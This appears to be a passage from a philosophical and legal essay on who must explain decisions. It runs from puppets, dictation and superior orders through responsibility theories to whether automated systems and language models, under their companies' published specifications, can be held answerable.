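The argument is sound as far as step 3, but hardly anyone is a puppet in the strict sense. A man whose finger someone else forces onto a trigger would be one, but an employee who carries out an order has at least decided to carry it out. A puppet may still have useful information. Even if Helen had dictated the whole sale, Paul could tell her what Mr Okafor said and when, as an eyewitness would.

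Step 5 needs a further premise, because someone who makes a choice owes an explanation only if somebody else is entitled to one. Helen was selling her own house, so if she controlled Paul, she owes nobody an account. If a blackmailer had forced Paul to sell cheaply, she could sue the blackmailer or have him prosecuted, but the blackmailer never agreed to act for her. In Waldron's terms, he is open to forensic accountability but not to agent-accountability.

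Several people may also control the puppet at once. Lindberg quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that "responsibility is null and void when nobody knows who is responsible". Mill wanted one person to take all the praise and blame. Other scholars Lindberg cites think overlapping layers of accountability protect better against misuse of power.

### Acting under dictation

When a legislature gives a power to a particular official, that official must exercise it and may not simply do as somebody else says. Lawyers call a breach of this rule acting under dictation. Lindberg's puppet has nothing to explain because it never had any power, whereas an official who acts under dictation has to explain giving his power away.

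An English example is the Queen's Bench Division's *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The company wanted to dig sand and gravel from farmland in an area reserved for agriculture. The planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing, who had the legal power to decide. An inspector held a public inquiry, at which the Ministry of Agriculture objected. The housing minister rejected the appeal, explaining in his letter that he released land in these reserves for mineral working only if the Minister of Agriculture was not opposed, and that the objection still stood.

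The company asked the court to quash the refusal. The housing minister's lawyer argued that the letter implied, though it did not say, that the minister had weighed everything, found nothing exceptional about the case and therefore kept to his policy. Mr Justice Willis replied that the words could not mean that. In a long extract quoted in the Singapore High Court's *Komoco Motors Pte Ltd v Registrar of Vehicles and another* (2007), he asks how the housing minister's mind could be "open to persuasion" when his colleague's attitude was inflexible and well known before the inquiry began. Even excellent evidence from the company about the need for gravel would have had no chance of changing the result.

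Willis quashed the decision because he concluded that the housing minister had in effect delegated it to the Minister of Agriculture. In his view, the housing minister could have weighed the objection against everything else and found it decisive, but he could not rule out everything else in advance. Otherwise nobody would have answered for the choice between farmland and gravel, because the housing minister would have pointed to his colleague's objection and the colleague would have said that he had only objected.

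Unlike the minister in *Lavender*, who gave away his own power, the politician in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959) used a power that belonged to someone else. Frank Roncarelli owned a respected restaurant in Montreal, which had held a liquor licence for about 34 years. He was also a Jehovah's Witness, and the Witnesses' attacks on the Catholic Church had caused great anger in Quebec. The police were arresting hundreds of Witnesses for distributing literature without a licence, an offence with a maximum fine of $40. Roncarelli stood bail in about 390 of these cases, until the authorities began to demand cash in November 1946.

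Later that month the Witnesses distributed a fierce pamphlet called *Quebec's Burning Hate*. Maurice Duplessis, Quebec's premier and attorney general, considered it seditious and promised to act. A prosecutor investigating the pamphlet discovered that the man who had stood bail for so many Witnesses also held a liquor licence. The prosecutor told Edouard Archambault, the manager and only member of the Quebec Liquor Commission, which could legally cancel any licence "at its discretion".

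Archambault rang Duplessis, who told him to make sure that this was the same Roncarelli. After an investigator confirmed it, Archambault rang again, and Duplessis told him to take away the licence. Inspectors seized the restaurant's liquor without warning, and Duplessis told the press that he had ordered the cancellation. Roncarelli could not run the restaurant at a profit without a licence and closed it about six months later. No evidence showed that he had distributed the pamphlet.

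*The Legacy of Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (Cartier, 2010) describes how hard it was for Roncarelli to find someone to sue. He needed the chief justice's permission to sue Archambault, and the chief justice refused. He needed the attorney general's permission to sue the Commission. The attorney general was Duplessis, who announced his refusal at a press conference. Roncarelli's lawyers then sued Duplessis personally.

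In court Duplessis denied giving an order and said he had approved Archambault's suggestion. But he also said that Archambault would probably not have gone ahead against his wishes, and that a superior who approves a subordinate's suggestion is indirectly giving an order. The trial judge found that Duplessis's order had determined the outcome and awarded Roncarelli $8,123.53. An appeal court reversed this four to one, because the majority thought Archambault had made up his mind before he consulted Duplessis.

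The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Roncarelli six to three and raised the damages to $33,123.53. Mr Justice Martland could see no reason for Archambault to ring Duplessis except to ask what to do, and thought any decision Archambault had reached alone was "at most tentative". Mr Justice Rand wrote that Duplessis could properly have given only legal advice, but had made the cancellation his "personal act". Mr Justice Fauteux agreed that Archambault had surrendered the decision to Duplessis, and dissented only because Roncarelli had not given the month's notice that the law required. Seven of the nine judges therefore thought that Duplessis had made the decision.

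The majority relied on dictation, but also held that nobody, including the Commission, could cancel a liquor licence for reasons unrelated to liquor. The result still fits step 5 of the argument about puppets, since the man who dictated the cancellation had to pay damages.

The word "puppet" fits Archambault less well. He raised the matter, had Roncarelli's identity checked and, by his own account, intended to cancel the licence. Duplessis could have stopped him, so both men had a share in the decision. Archambault had as much to explain as Duplessis, but the law protected him from a lawsuit even though he had a choice. Rand noted that it might often be impossible to make the Commission give reasons for a cancellation, but in this case Duplessis had announced them himself.

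### Relying on someone else's judgement

Officials could hardly work without relying on one another, so courts have to distinguish relying on a colleague from obeying one. The Komoco case shows how difficult this can be. Singapore charged importers a registration fee based on the value of each car, which the Registrar of Vehicles had the power to determine. For decades registrars had used the figures that the customs department calculated for its own taxes. After an audit, Customs raised its valuation of cars that Komoco had imported, and the Registrar asked the company for another S$7 million in fees on 17,448 of them. Komoco's advisers spent about two hours telling her why Customs was wrong, but she kept to the Customs figures.

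The Singapore High Court held that the Registrar had closed her mind to Komoco's arguments and let Customs decide for her. The judge cited a letter in which she said she would collect the money "subject to further advice" from Customs.

The Singapore Court of Appeal reversed this in *Registrar of Vehicles v Komoco Motors Pte Ltd* (2008). The judges accepted the rule against taking instructions but held that the Registrar had not broken it. She had chosen to use the Customs figures, and for good reasons. Customs had more information than she did, and an importer could challenge a valuation with Customs and then in court. Once she had made that choice, only arithmetic remained. The judges also found that she had genuinely considered what Komoco's advisers told her.

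The same defence would not have worked for the housing minister in *Lavender*, even though the Ministry of Agriculture knew more about farmland than he did. A car's value is one fact used to calculate a fee, but whether to sacrifice farmland for gravel was the whole question he had to decide, and knowing about farmland does not qualify anyone to say how much gravel the country needs. The company also could not appeal against the agriculture minister's objection. An official can therefore use another person's answer and remain accountable if she can say why she trusts it and will listen to someone who says it is wrong.

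### Following orders

Employers discipline people for things their supervisors told them to do, and courts have convicted soldiers who obeyed their officers. If acting on someone else's will removed accountability, both practices would look unjust.

The judges at Nuremberg faced this question when they tried leading Nazis after the Second World War. Under the tribunal's charter, orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, though they could reduce his punishment. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the rule as Principle IV of the Nuremberg Principles. It holds that a person who acted on orders from his government or a superior remains responsible, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". An order alone doesn't show that such a choice was impossible, because people can disobey orders.

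Refusing can be very dangerous, though. Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting hundreds of unarmed men near Srebrenica in July 1995. He said he had objected at first, and that his commander had told him to join the victims if he felt sorry for them. He thought he had killed about seventy people. In 1997 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal ruled by three to two that duress, a threat of this kind, could never be a complete defence to killing innocent people, though it could reduce the sentence. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenters, thought it might be a defence if the victims would have died whatever the soldier did. Erdemović eventually received five years in prison.

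The judges disagreed about whether the threat could excuse Erdemović, but on Duff's account, offering an excuse is a way of answering for an action. The man whose finger someone else forced onto the trigger needs no excuse, because he can deny that he acted at all. Erdemović had far less freedom than Paul, but he was not a puppet. He could describe what he faced and what he chose, and his explanation affected his sentence.

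Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, an order relieves a person of criminal responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. A soldier who burns down a barn on orders may meet all three conditions, because only headquarters knows whether the war effort requires it.

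Article 33 is mostly about what the soldier knew. The soldier at the barn could have refused, and he can explain why he trusted the order. The officer who gave it has to explain why he wanted the barn burned. Each owes an account of a different decision, so the duty to explain does not simply pass from the person who obeys to the person who commands, as step 5 might suggest.

### Control without alternatives

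The test in Principle IV is whether a choice was possible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be morally responsible even if he could not have done anything else. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet Black seems to make no difference to whether Jones is responsible for it.

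Archambault would have been in a similar position if he had already decided to cancel the licence, as the appeal court believed, and Duplessis would have forced him to cancel it anyway. He could not have saved the licence, but he would still have had his own reasons for cancelling it, and Roncarelli could sensibly have asked for them.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory around such cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), comparing the cases to a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. The learner steers right, and if she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and steered right for her. She cannot make the car go anywhere else, but she is the one guiding it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and think it is the only control that moral responsibility requires. A person has it if the process that leads to her action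 is responsive to reasons and is her own.

Fischer and Ravizza test responsiveness by imagining the same process at work in other circumstances. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and some of those reasons must be moral. An estate agent would fail if she saw an extra £20,000 as a reason to risk a buyer who needs a mortgage, but didn't see an extra £30,000 as one. She must also be able to act on the reasons she recognises, but this requirement is much weaker. She meets it if there is one possible situation in which she would have a sufficient reason to act differently and would do so for that reason.

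Alfred Mele objected that this is too little. He described an agoraphobic man who cannot bring himself to attend his daughter's wedding next door, but would run outside if his house were on fire. The man would respond to one reason, yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding. An agent can have too little freedom in the same way. If Paul would have taken the mortgage offer only with a gun to his head, Helen would learn more by asking what had happened to him than by asking why he preferred cash.

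Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the person's own, which depends on her past. She must have come to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world, and to accept that others may fairly praise or resent her for them. She must also have formed these beliefs in an appropriate way from her own experience, so implanted beliefs don't meet the requirement.

### Values that came from someone else

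Derk Pereboom doubts that any such theory succeeds. His four-case argument, which he revised in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), concerns a Professor Plum who kills a woman called White for his own advantage:

1. Just before Plum considers what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and this leads him to decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads to the same decision.
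3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but he lives in a world where the past and the laws of nature make every decision inevitable.

In every case Plum acts on desires he approves of, and he can recognise and respond to reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. By "responsible" he means deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong.

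Philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with a determined world have replied in two main ways. Some look for a difference between the cases. Fischer and Ravizza can say that a manipulated Plum never made the process his own, though this works better against the button than against childhood training, which everybody receives in some form. Fischer has also suggested that a manipulated person may be responsible without being blameworthy. Michael McKenna instead starts with the fourth case. He argues that nobody has shown that an ordinary person in a determined world isn't responsible, so if the cases are alike, it is also an open question whether Plum is responsible when the neuroscientists press the button.

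McKenna's reply shows that the argument can run in either direction, so the dispute depends on whether one is more confident about the manipulated Plum or the ordinary one. Many people will find the manipulated case clearer, which helps Pereboom. But he also needs them to see no important difference between a button pressed this morning and a selfish upbringing, which is harder to accept.

Suppose Paul joined his firm at sixteen, and its founder taught him for years that cash always beats a mortgage. Fischer and Ravizza would hold him responsible for preferring cash if he can still recognise a good mortgage offer and has come to accept that others may judge his choices. McKenna's approach could hold him responsible even if the founder had used a brain implant. Frankfurt would also hold him responsible in that case if Paul wholeheartedly stood behind his preference, however he came by it.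 Pereboom would say that if the training determined the choice, Paul does not deserve blame for it.

Even so, Pereboom thinks people may reasonably ask a wrongdoer why he did it and whether he now thinks it was right, because the answers can help to change his later behavior. On his view, Helen could still ask Paul why he took the cash. The manipulation argument challenges blaming people because they deserve it much more than it challenges asking them for reasons.

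For Helen's purposes, it matters whether telling Paul something could change what he does. If he learned to love cash from the founder but would reconsider on hearing that the seller of the flat could wait until August, he is the right person to ask. If the founder listened in and pressed a button whenever Paul wavered, Helen would need to talk to the founder. Even with ordinary training, the founder has something to explain too, since he decided what to teach. (The question of who should explain also arises with machines whose designers chose their goals.)

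### How closely to control an official

If discretion makes an agent accountable, perhaps the people who delegate work should allow plenty of it. In 1940 and 1941, as government agencies in the United States were taking on much more work, Friedrich and Finer argued over the duties of civil servants, and partly over how much discretion they should have.

Friedrich argued in *Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility* that officials make policy as they apply it, often in technical matters that politicians don't understand, so elected politicians could no longer settle policy and leave officials to carry it out. Responsible conduct, he wrote, "is not so much enforced as it is elicited". He thought a responsible official must respond to both technical knowledge and popular feeling, and that other experts were often the best judges of whether she had used that knowledge properly.

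Finer replied in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* that this confused two meanings of "responsibility". In the first, X is accountable for Y to Z. The second is a personal sense of moral obligation, which an official can feel strongly while doing something the public never wanted. Finer wanted elected representatives to direct officials "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible".

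Finer was right that a conscience is not a forum. Archambault and Duplessis both seem to have believed sincerely that they were doing their duty, but their sincerity gave Roncarelli no way to question them. But if politicians directed officials in every detail, the officials would be puppets with nothing to justify except their obedience. Parliament would have to answer for how long an inspector spent looking at each bridge. Finer concedes with the words "technically feasible" that this cannot happen. The official has to decide whatever the instructions leave open, and she should have to explain those decisions to someone.

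Friedrich saw more clearly how much they leave open. His difficulty is that the more an official relies on expert judgement, the more she has to explain and the fewer people can follow her explanation. Fellow experts can help question her, as a surveyor could help Helen question Paul, but they cannot replace the public or its representatives. An engineers' association can judge whether a bridge was safe, but not whether a town should have gone without it for three months.

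Detailed control is therefore partly an alternative to accountability, as Burke's dealings with Bristol suggested. A principal who gives precise instructions takes on more of the explaining herself.

### What a clerk answers for

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin showed in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that people use "discretion" for different amounts of freedom. A lieutenant might order a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant does not choose the standard, but he must use judgement to apply it, for example in deciding whether four years in a quiet garrison count for more than one year at the front. If the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men, the sergeant also chooses the standard, which Dworkin called discretion in a strong sense.

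Under the stricter order, the sergeant must explain why he thought these five men were the most experienced, but the lieutenant must explain why experience mattered. Under the looser order, the sergeant must explain both the standard he used and the men he chose, and he still could not defend picking the five who owed him money. Rand made a similar point about the Liquor Commission, whose power to cancel licences "at its discretion" looked unlimited. He asked whether it could refuse a man a licence because of the colour of his hair, and answered that no discretion in public regulation allows that.

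An example at the lower end of the scale is a clerk in a council office that helps elderly people with their heating bills. Applications must arrive by 31 January. An eighty-year-old man puts his form through the letterbox at six that evening, after the office has closed. The clerk opens it the next morning, stamps it 1 February and refuses it as late. She didn't choose the deadline and can't extend it.

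She still has to explain why she treated the day she opened the envelope as the day it arrived, when the rule did not tell her to. If the council allows late applications from people who have been ill, she should also be able to say whether she asked him about his health. If her supervisor had told her to stamp all post with the date she opened it, the supervisor would have to defend that instruction, and the councillors would have to defend the deadline.

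| Person | What they could decide | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | How to apply the deadline to this form | Why she counted it as late, and whether she checked for exceptions |
| Supervisor | How the office handles its post | Why forms get the date on which someone opens them |
| Councillors | The deadline and the exceptions | Why they chose 31 January, and who may apply late |

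Lindberg similarly describes officials inside a bureaucracy as accountable for following rules and regulations when they carry out decisions made above them. He also notes that an agent need not be accountable for everything he has power to decide. An agent can therefore be required to justify only what falls within his discretion, and his relationship with the person asking determines how much of that the person may ask about. British ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants*. But when a minister answers for a clerk's mistake, the clerk must still explain it to her supervisor.

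If the clerk had applied the deadline correctly and no exception fitted, "I followed the rule" would fully justify her decision. Unlike Paul, who had to choose between two acceptable offers, she would have had no choice of her own to defend. But she may be the only person in the building who knows that elderly people keep bringing their forms in after closing time. If she can report this to her supervisor and doesn't, she also has to explain why not.

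## Can an automated system be the one that answers?

Suppose the council uses a program to replace the clerk who refused the old man's late application. The program compares the date on each form with 31 January and prints a letter. The supervisor and the councillors still have to explain the rules they made, but the clerk who used to explain how those rules applied to a particular form is gone.

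The program would have to meet the same conditions she did to take over her share. She had some discretion, acted for reasons, and could explain them, and her supervisor could do something about it if she refused to.

### Discretion

Kacianka and colleagues think some machines already have enough discretion for accountability to make sense. They regard machines as objects, but ones that can make decisions. A delivery drone won't suddenly decide to abandon its task as a person might, but it may have enough freedom in choosing its route that its owner needs to ask why it took a particular one. They think accountability makes sense for a system that, without human help, makes decisions and explores what would happen under different choices. They exclude automatic and deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output. When one of those goes wrong, they say, whoever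 built or operated it is to blame, and engineers only need to find the fault.

They describe such systems with structural causal models, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model has three parts, written M = (U, V, F). U is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. V is a set of endogenous variables, and F contains a function for each of them that determines its value from the values of the other variables.

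The following example is invented and is not from their paper. The old man applied late because he was ill. The council is testing two programs. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- U contains H (the supervisor is willing to allow his late form) and B (he was ill in January).
- V contains P (she enters her permission), D (a doctor's letter reaches the office) and O (the program awards him the money).
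- F sets P = H and D = B. In the copying program, O = P. In the checking program, O = P × D, so it pays only if there is both permission and a letter.

| Permission (P) | Doctor's letter (D) | Copying program pays (O) | Checking program pays (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If H and B are both 1, either program pays him. To test whether each would have paid without the doctor's letter, we keep H and B as they were, cut the link from B to D, set D to 0 and work out O again. The copying program still gives 1, but the checking program gives 1 × 0 = 0. The copying program only repeats the supervisor's instruction in another form, which makes it a puppet in Lindberg's sense. The checking program's result depends on the evidence as well as her instruction.

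A thermostat passes the same test. If its owner sets it to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when the room is at 18 and off when the room is at 22. The owner's instruction is the same in both cases, so what the thermostat does also depends on the room's temperature. But nobody expects a thermostat to justify itself, so discretion must require more than an output that depends on evidence.

The thermostat's designer decided in advance what it would do at every temperature. Likewise, whoever wrote the checking program decided that only a doctor's letter would count, and can explain why a neighbour's letter wouldn't. A system has discretion in a fuller sense if its instructions leave open which considerations count and how much. If the council instead uses a language model and tells it to treat late applicants fairly, the model's output determines whether a neighbour's letter is good enough,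 and whether a week in hospital excuses a form that is ten days late. The council and the company that trained the model have a great deal to explain, but neither considered those questions in his case.

This difference doesn't match the one between deterministic systems and others. A puppet carries out another's will, but a deterministic system's inputs settle its output, and nobody need have wanted or foreseen that output. A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position can still beat the people who wrote it. Adding randomness would not help either, since a thermostat that sometimes tossed a coin would have no more to explain than an ordinary one. (Manipulation arguments raise a similar question about people.)

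An example from Kacianka and colleagues also counts against inferring "puppet" from "deterministic". The Roman general Titus Manlius ordered his troops to stay at their posts. His son fought a duel with an enemy commander who had insulted him, and the general had his son executed. In their causal model, the insults lead to the son's reaction, the reaction to the duel, and the duel to the breach of discipline. For simplicity, each variable passes its value on to the next. In the model, the son's conduct is therefore as deterministic as the copying program's, but they still treat him as an agent who owed an account.

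Perhaps they had in mind systems so simple that the makers chose every response in advance. They would then be right to exclude such systems, but the reason would be that a person had already made each decision.

### Reasons

A system needs more than discretion to be answerable, since a coin can settle an open question without having any reasons. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List makes one of the best cases that an artificial system could have what is needed, comparing such systems with companies and other organised groups. On his account, an agent must represent how the world is, have goals for how it should be, and be able to act on both. To be fit to be held responsible, it must also face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options in moral terms, and have enough control to choose between them. These conditions do not include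 having a human body or feelings, and people already hold companies responsible for what they do.

List's earlier work with Philip Pettit showed that a group's reasoning can differ from that of its members, which counts against the reply that a company understands things only because the people in it do. Suppose three directors agree to buy a warehouse if it is both cheap enough and close enough to their customers. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is cheap but too far away, and Carla thinks it is close but too expensive. If they vote on each point separately, both points pass by two to one and the company buys the warehouse, even though Ben and Carla would each have refused. A journalist who asked each director what they would have done would wrongly conclude that the company had decided not to buy.

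This supports List's claim that something other than a human being can act on reasons of its own. It gives less support to the claim that a machine can, because all the judgements behind the company's decision came from people who understood what they were voting on. List argues only that artificial systems might qualify under certain conditions.

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2023) asks whether it makes as little sense to be angry with an AI system that behaves like an agent as with a car that breaks down. He thinks people should take what philosophers call the objective attitude towards such systems, which means treating them as things to manage, not people to resent. He applies this to answerability as well as to attributability and accountability.

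Tollon's view is more persuasive about resentment than about questions. A supervisor who feels nothing towards the council's language model can still ask why it refused the old man, and point out that it misread his hospital letter. If the correction changes this decision, and the model then treats similar letters the same way, its output follows a pattern of reasons that she can examine. If it accepts a letter from one hospital and rejects an identical one from another, it fails the test that Fischer and Ravizza set for people. Systems may differ in this respect, and only testing can show whether a particular one passes.

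Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the process be the agent's own, is harder for a machine to meet. A company can train a model to write that it accepts responsibility for its mistakes, but the result looks much like the implanted beliefs they rule out.

### A letter that nobody meant to send

Courts sometimes have to rule on whether anyone has made a decision at all. The Federal Court of Australia faced this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to both men, and in December 2014 he typed some details into a computerised template. The system produced and posted a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by the end of January.

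The officer had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant to arrange payment of the tax while the office considered the interest, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. In May 2016 the office agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office could not do this because it had already decided the matter in the letter.

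All three judges thought that the letter, on its natural reading, offered to settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the office had made no decision to cancel the interest, because no official had reached a conclusion about it. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, explains that the majority required both a mental process and an outward act expressing the conclusion. Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal because it had too little prospect of success (Campbell, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, 2018).

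Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether sending the letter was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but this officer had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his ordinary job. Kerr compared the letter to one the officer had dictated, received back with a mistake in it, and signed without checking. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown such a letter by saying it did not match their thoughts. The majority expected cases like this to be rare, but Kerr doubted it and wrote that the usual idea of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

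The software in *Pintarich* only filled in a template, so the case does not show that a more capable system could never decide anything. But it shows the danger of making a human mental process essential. If a system handled a whole application and no official ever thought about it, the applicant might have no decision to rely on or to challenge. Kerr's test avoids this by looking at what the agency did and not at what was in anyone's head. (The tax office could have argued instead that the letter contained a decision but an invalid one, though it chose not to.)

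Parliaments can also avoid the problem by legislating. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. Such a law prevents the agency from claiming that nobody decided, though it doesn't make the program an official.

### Giving the account

A machine may be able to record far more about its conduct than Paul or the clerk could. Kacianka and colleagues discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, describing the car as the agent and its video and log data as the account. But Uber's developers had disabled the car's collision avoidance because it interfered with the computer's control. A log might show that the function was off, but it could not serve as a defence of the developers' choice to turn it off. The log would be material for an account, like the file of 200 emails that Paul might have sent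 to Helen.

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defines accountability much as Bovens does and argues that people often can't question today's AI, discuss its conduct with it, or sanction it. Even professionals may not understand how it works, and the people who control it may be powerful enough to refuse questions.

He illustrates this with a Houston school district that used a company's secret algorithm to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The district used the ratings to help decide which teachers to dismiss and which to give a pay rise, but neither the district nor the teachers could find out how the software had produced them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the system. Secrecy was a large part of the problem, and the company could have ended it by disclosing the algorithm. A system that even its makers cannot interpret is a harder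 case, because nobody has an explanation to release.

Kun's example of accountability done well is an audit of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job applicants. The company's rule was that no group's success rate should fall below 80% of the most successful group's. An outside team checked whether the company tested for this properly, and whether an error or an attacker could bypass the test. Employees helped the team with the code, and the company had 30 days to fix any fault before the team published it. The arrangement worked, but it was people at pymetrics who answered the auditors' questions. Kun mostly shows how people can be accountable for AI, and often writes of putting questions about an AI to "a responsible party".

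Cranefield and Oren want software agents both to give accounts and to demand them. In their earthquake story, the operator questions a rescue robot as well as the late delivery robot. Unlike a log, the robots can answer follow-up questions. After changing the rule about old maps, the operator also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. The next day is very cold, and a drone's battery fails in mid-air. The operator's supervisor questions him and the drone, and learns that its battery check ignored temperature, probably because a warm country had donated the drone. A few days later, several more drones stop working. The supervisor traces the fault to the postponed maintenance and finds that the operator had not consulted a technician.

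Nobody has built this system, and Cranefield and Oren present the story as a reason for research. They list difficulties such as how to tell whether an account soundly explains what happened. Still, the story shows that a robot's answers could be useful even if it has little discretion. The delivery robot didn't choose the rule about old maps. It could say only that it had followed the rule, as the clerk might, but that was enough for the operator to see that the rule was bad. The operator was the one who had to defend his decisions about the maps and the maintenance.

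Cranefield and Oren disagree with Kacianka and colleagues about whether a machine could ask the questions. Kacianka and colleagues allow one technical system to monitor and correct another, but they require the principal to be a natural or legal person whom others can sue. The two positions are closer than they look, because a program could question a robot on a person's behalf, much as a surveyor could question Paul for Helen, if that person remained answerable for what the program did with the answers.

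(Whether a system's explanations of its own conduct are true is a separate problem.)

### What two companies ask of their models

Language models can already answer follow-up questions, and two of the leading companies have published what they expect of their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026.

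Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models whose instructions to follow. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Claude should weigh instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the people who use those products. Above all, Claude should not undermine Anthropic's legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

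The companies describe refusal somewhat differently. Anthropic lets Claude act as a conscientious objector, meaning it can openly decline a task. OpenAI requires its models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

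The difference is smaller than the one between Friedrich, who trusted officials' judgement, and Finer, who wanted politicians to direct officials in detail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Both companies therefore give their models some discretion and keep the power to correct how the models use it.

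The rules on disclosure bear most directly on answerability. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, which are three of the six parts of an adequate account. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. If it declines to help, it must be open about that, but it may withhold its reasons when it thinks that prudent.

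That last permission, to refuse without giving a reason, leaves out the most important part of an account. There can be good grounds for it, since an explanation might reveal something dangerous, and the estate agents in *Kelly v. Cooper* were also right to keep a secret from their client. A user who knows that Claude has declined can look for help elsewhere, but can't tell without a reason whether the refusal was sensible. Someone else, such as the operator or Anthropic, would have to be able to ask for the reason.

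Neither document gives users a right to an explanation. Both describe good conduct, as Friedrich and Finer did for officials. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not live up to the constitution and promises to be open about where Claude falls short, for example in its published model reports, in which the company accounts for the model's conduct. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A model has the most discretion in hard cases, and people will most want to know its reasons in them.

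### Consequences

Kun writes that accountability requires sanctions, because only the prospect of a sanction can make a powerful actor take part. It is not obvious what a sanction would be for a machine. Cranefield and Oren suggest that a software agent designed to be rational would put more effort into tasks it might have to account for, to avoid a penalty. They also think it wouldn't become too cautious, the way people sometimes do when they expect criticism.

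A penalty would influence the machine in this way only if its designers had made it treat the penalty as a loss. Designers who can do that can often correct the behaviour directly. In the earthquake story, the operator gives the robots a new limit for old maps and a new way to check batteries, without punishing them. Penalties would be more useful in the open systems that interest Cranefield and Oren, where robots belong to different organisations and the operator may not be able to alter their software. The operator could stop giving work to a robot that did not explain its actions, which would give its owner a reason to fix it.

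The law could try to expose machines to consequences by making them legal persons, which can own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots. That year, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* that this would be unwise, though they accepted that the law can make almost anything a legal person. A robot has no money unless someone gives it some, and no fear of prison. A company could assign its riskiest work to a robot with an empty bank account, and anyone the robot injured could win in court but collect nothing, while the people who profited kept their money.

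List's comparison with companies suggests a reply. Investors can also hide behind a company with no assets, and lawmakers have responded with rules on capital and insurance without abolishing companies. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if they can function as moral agents or if someone has agreed to accept liability. Compulsory insurance would answer much of the objection about money. But an insurer or owner would then bear the loss, and the injured person could be compensated without ever learning why the robot had hurt them.

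Kacianka and colleagues want a principal whom others can sue for a similar reason. The machine answers to its owner, who answers to the courts. They support this with experiments in which a gardener used a fertiliser his employer had forbidden, and the plants died. Almost everyone named the gardener, not the fertiliser, as the cause. The result shows that people attribute harm to the person who broke a rule rather than to an object, which if anything counts against treating a machine as the agent. But the experiments reveal little about how people would judge a machine that, unlike fertiliser, chose between applicants and explained itself.

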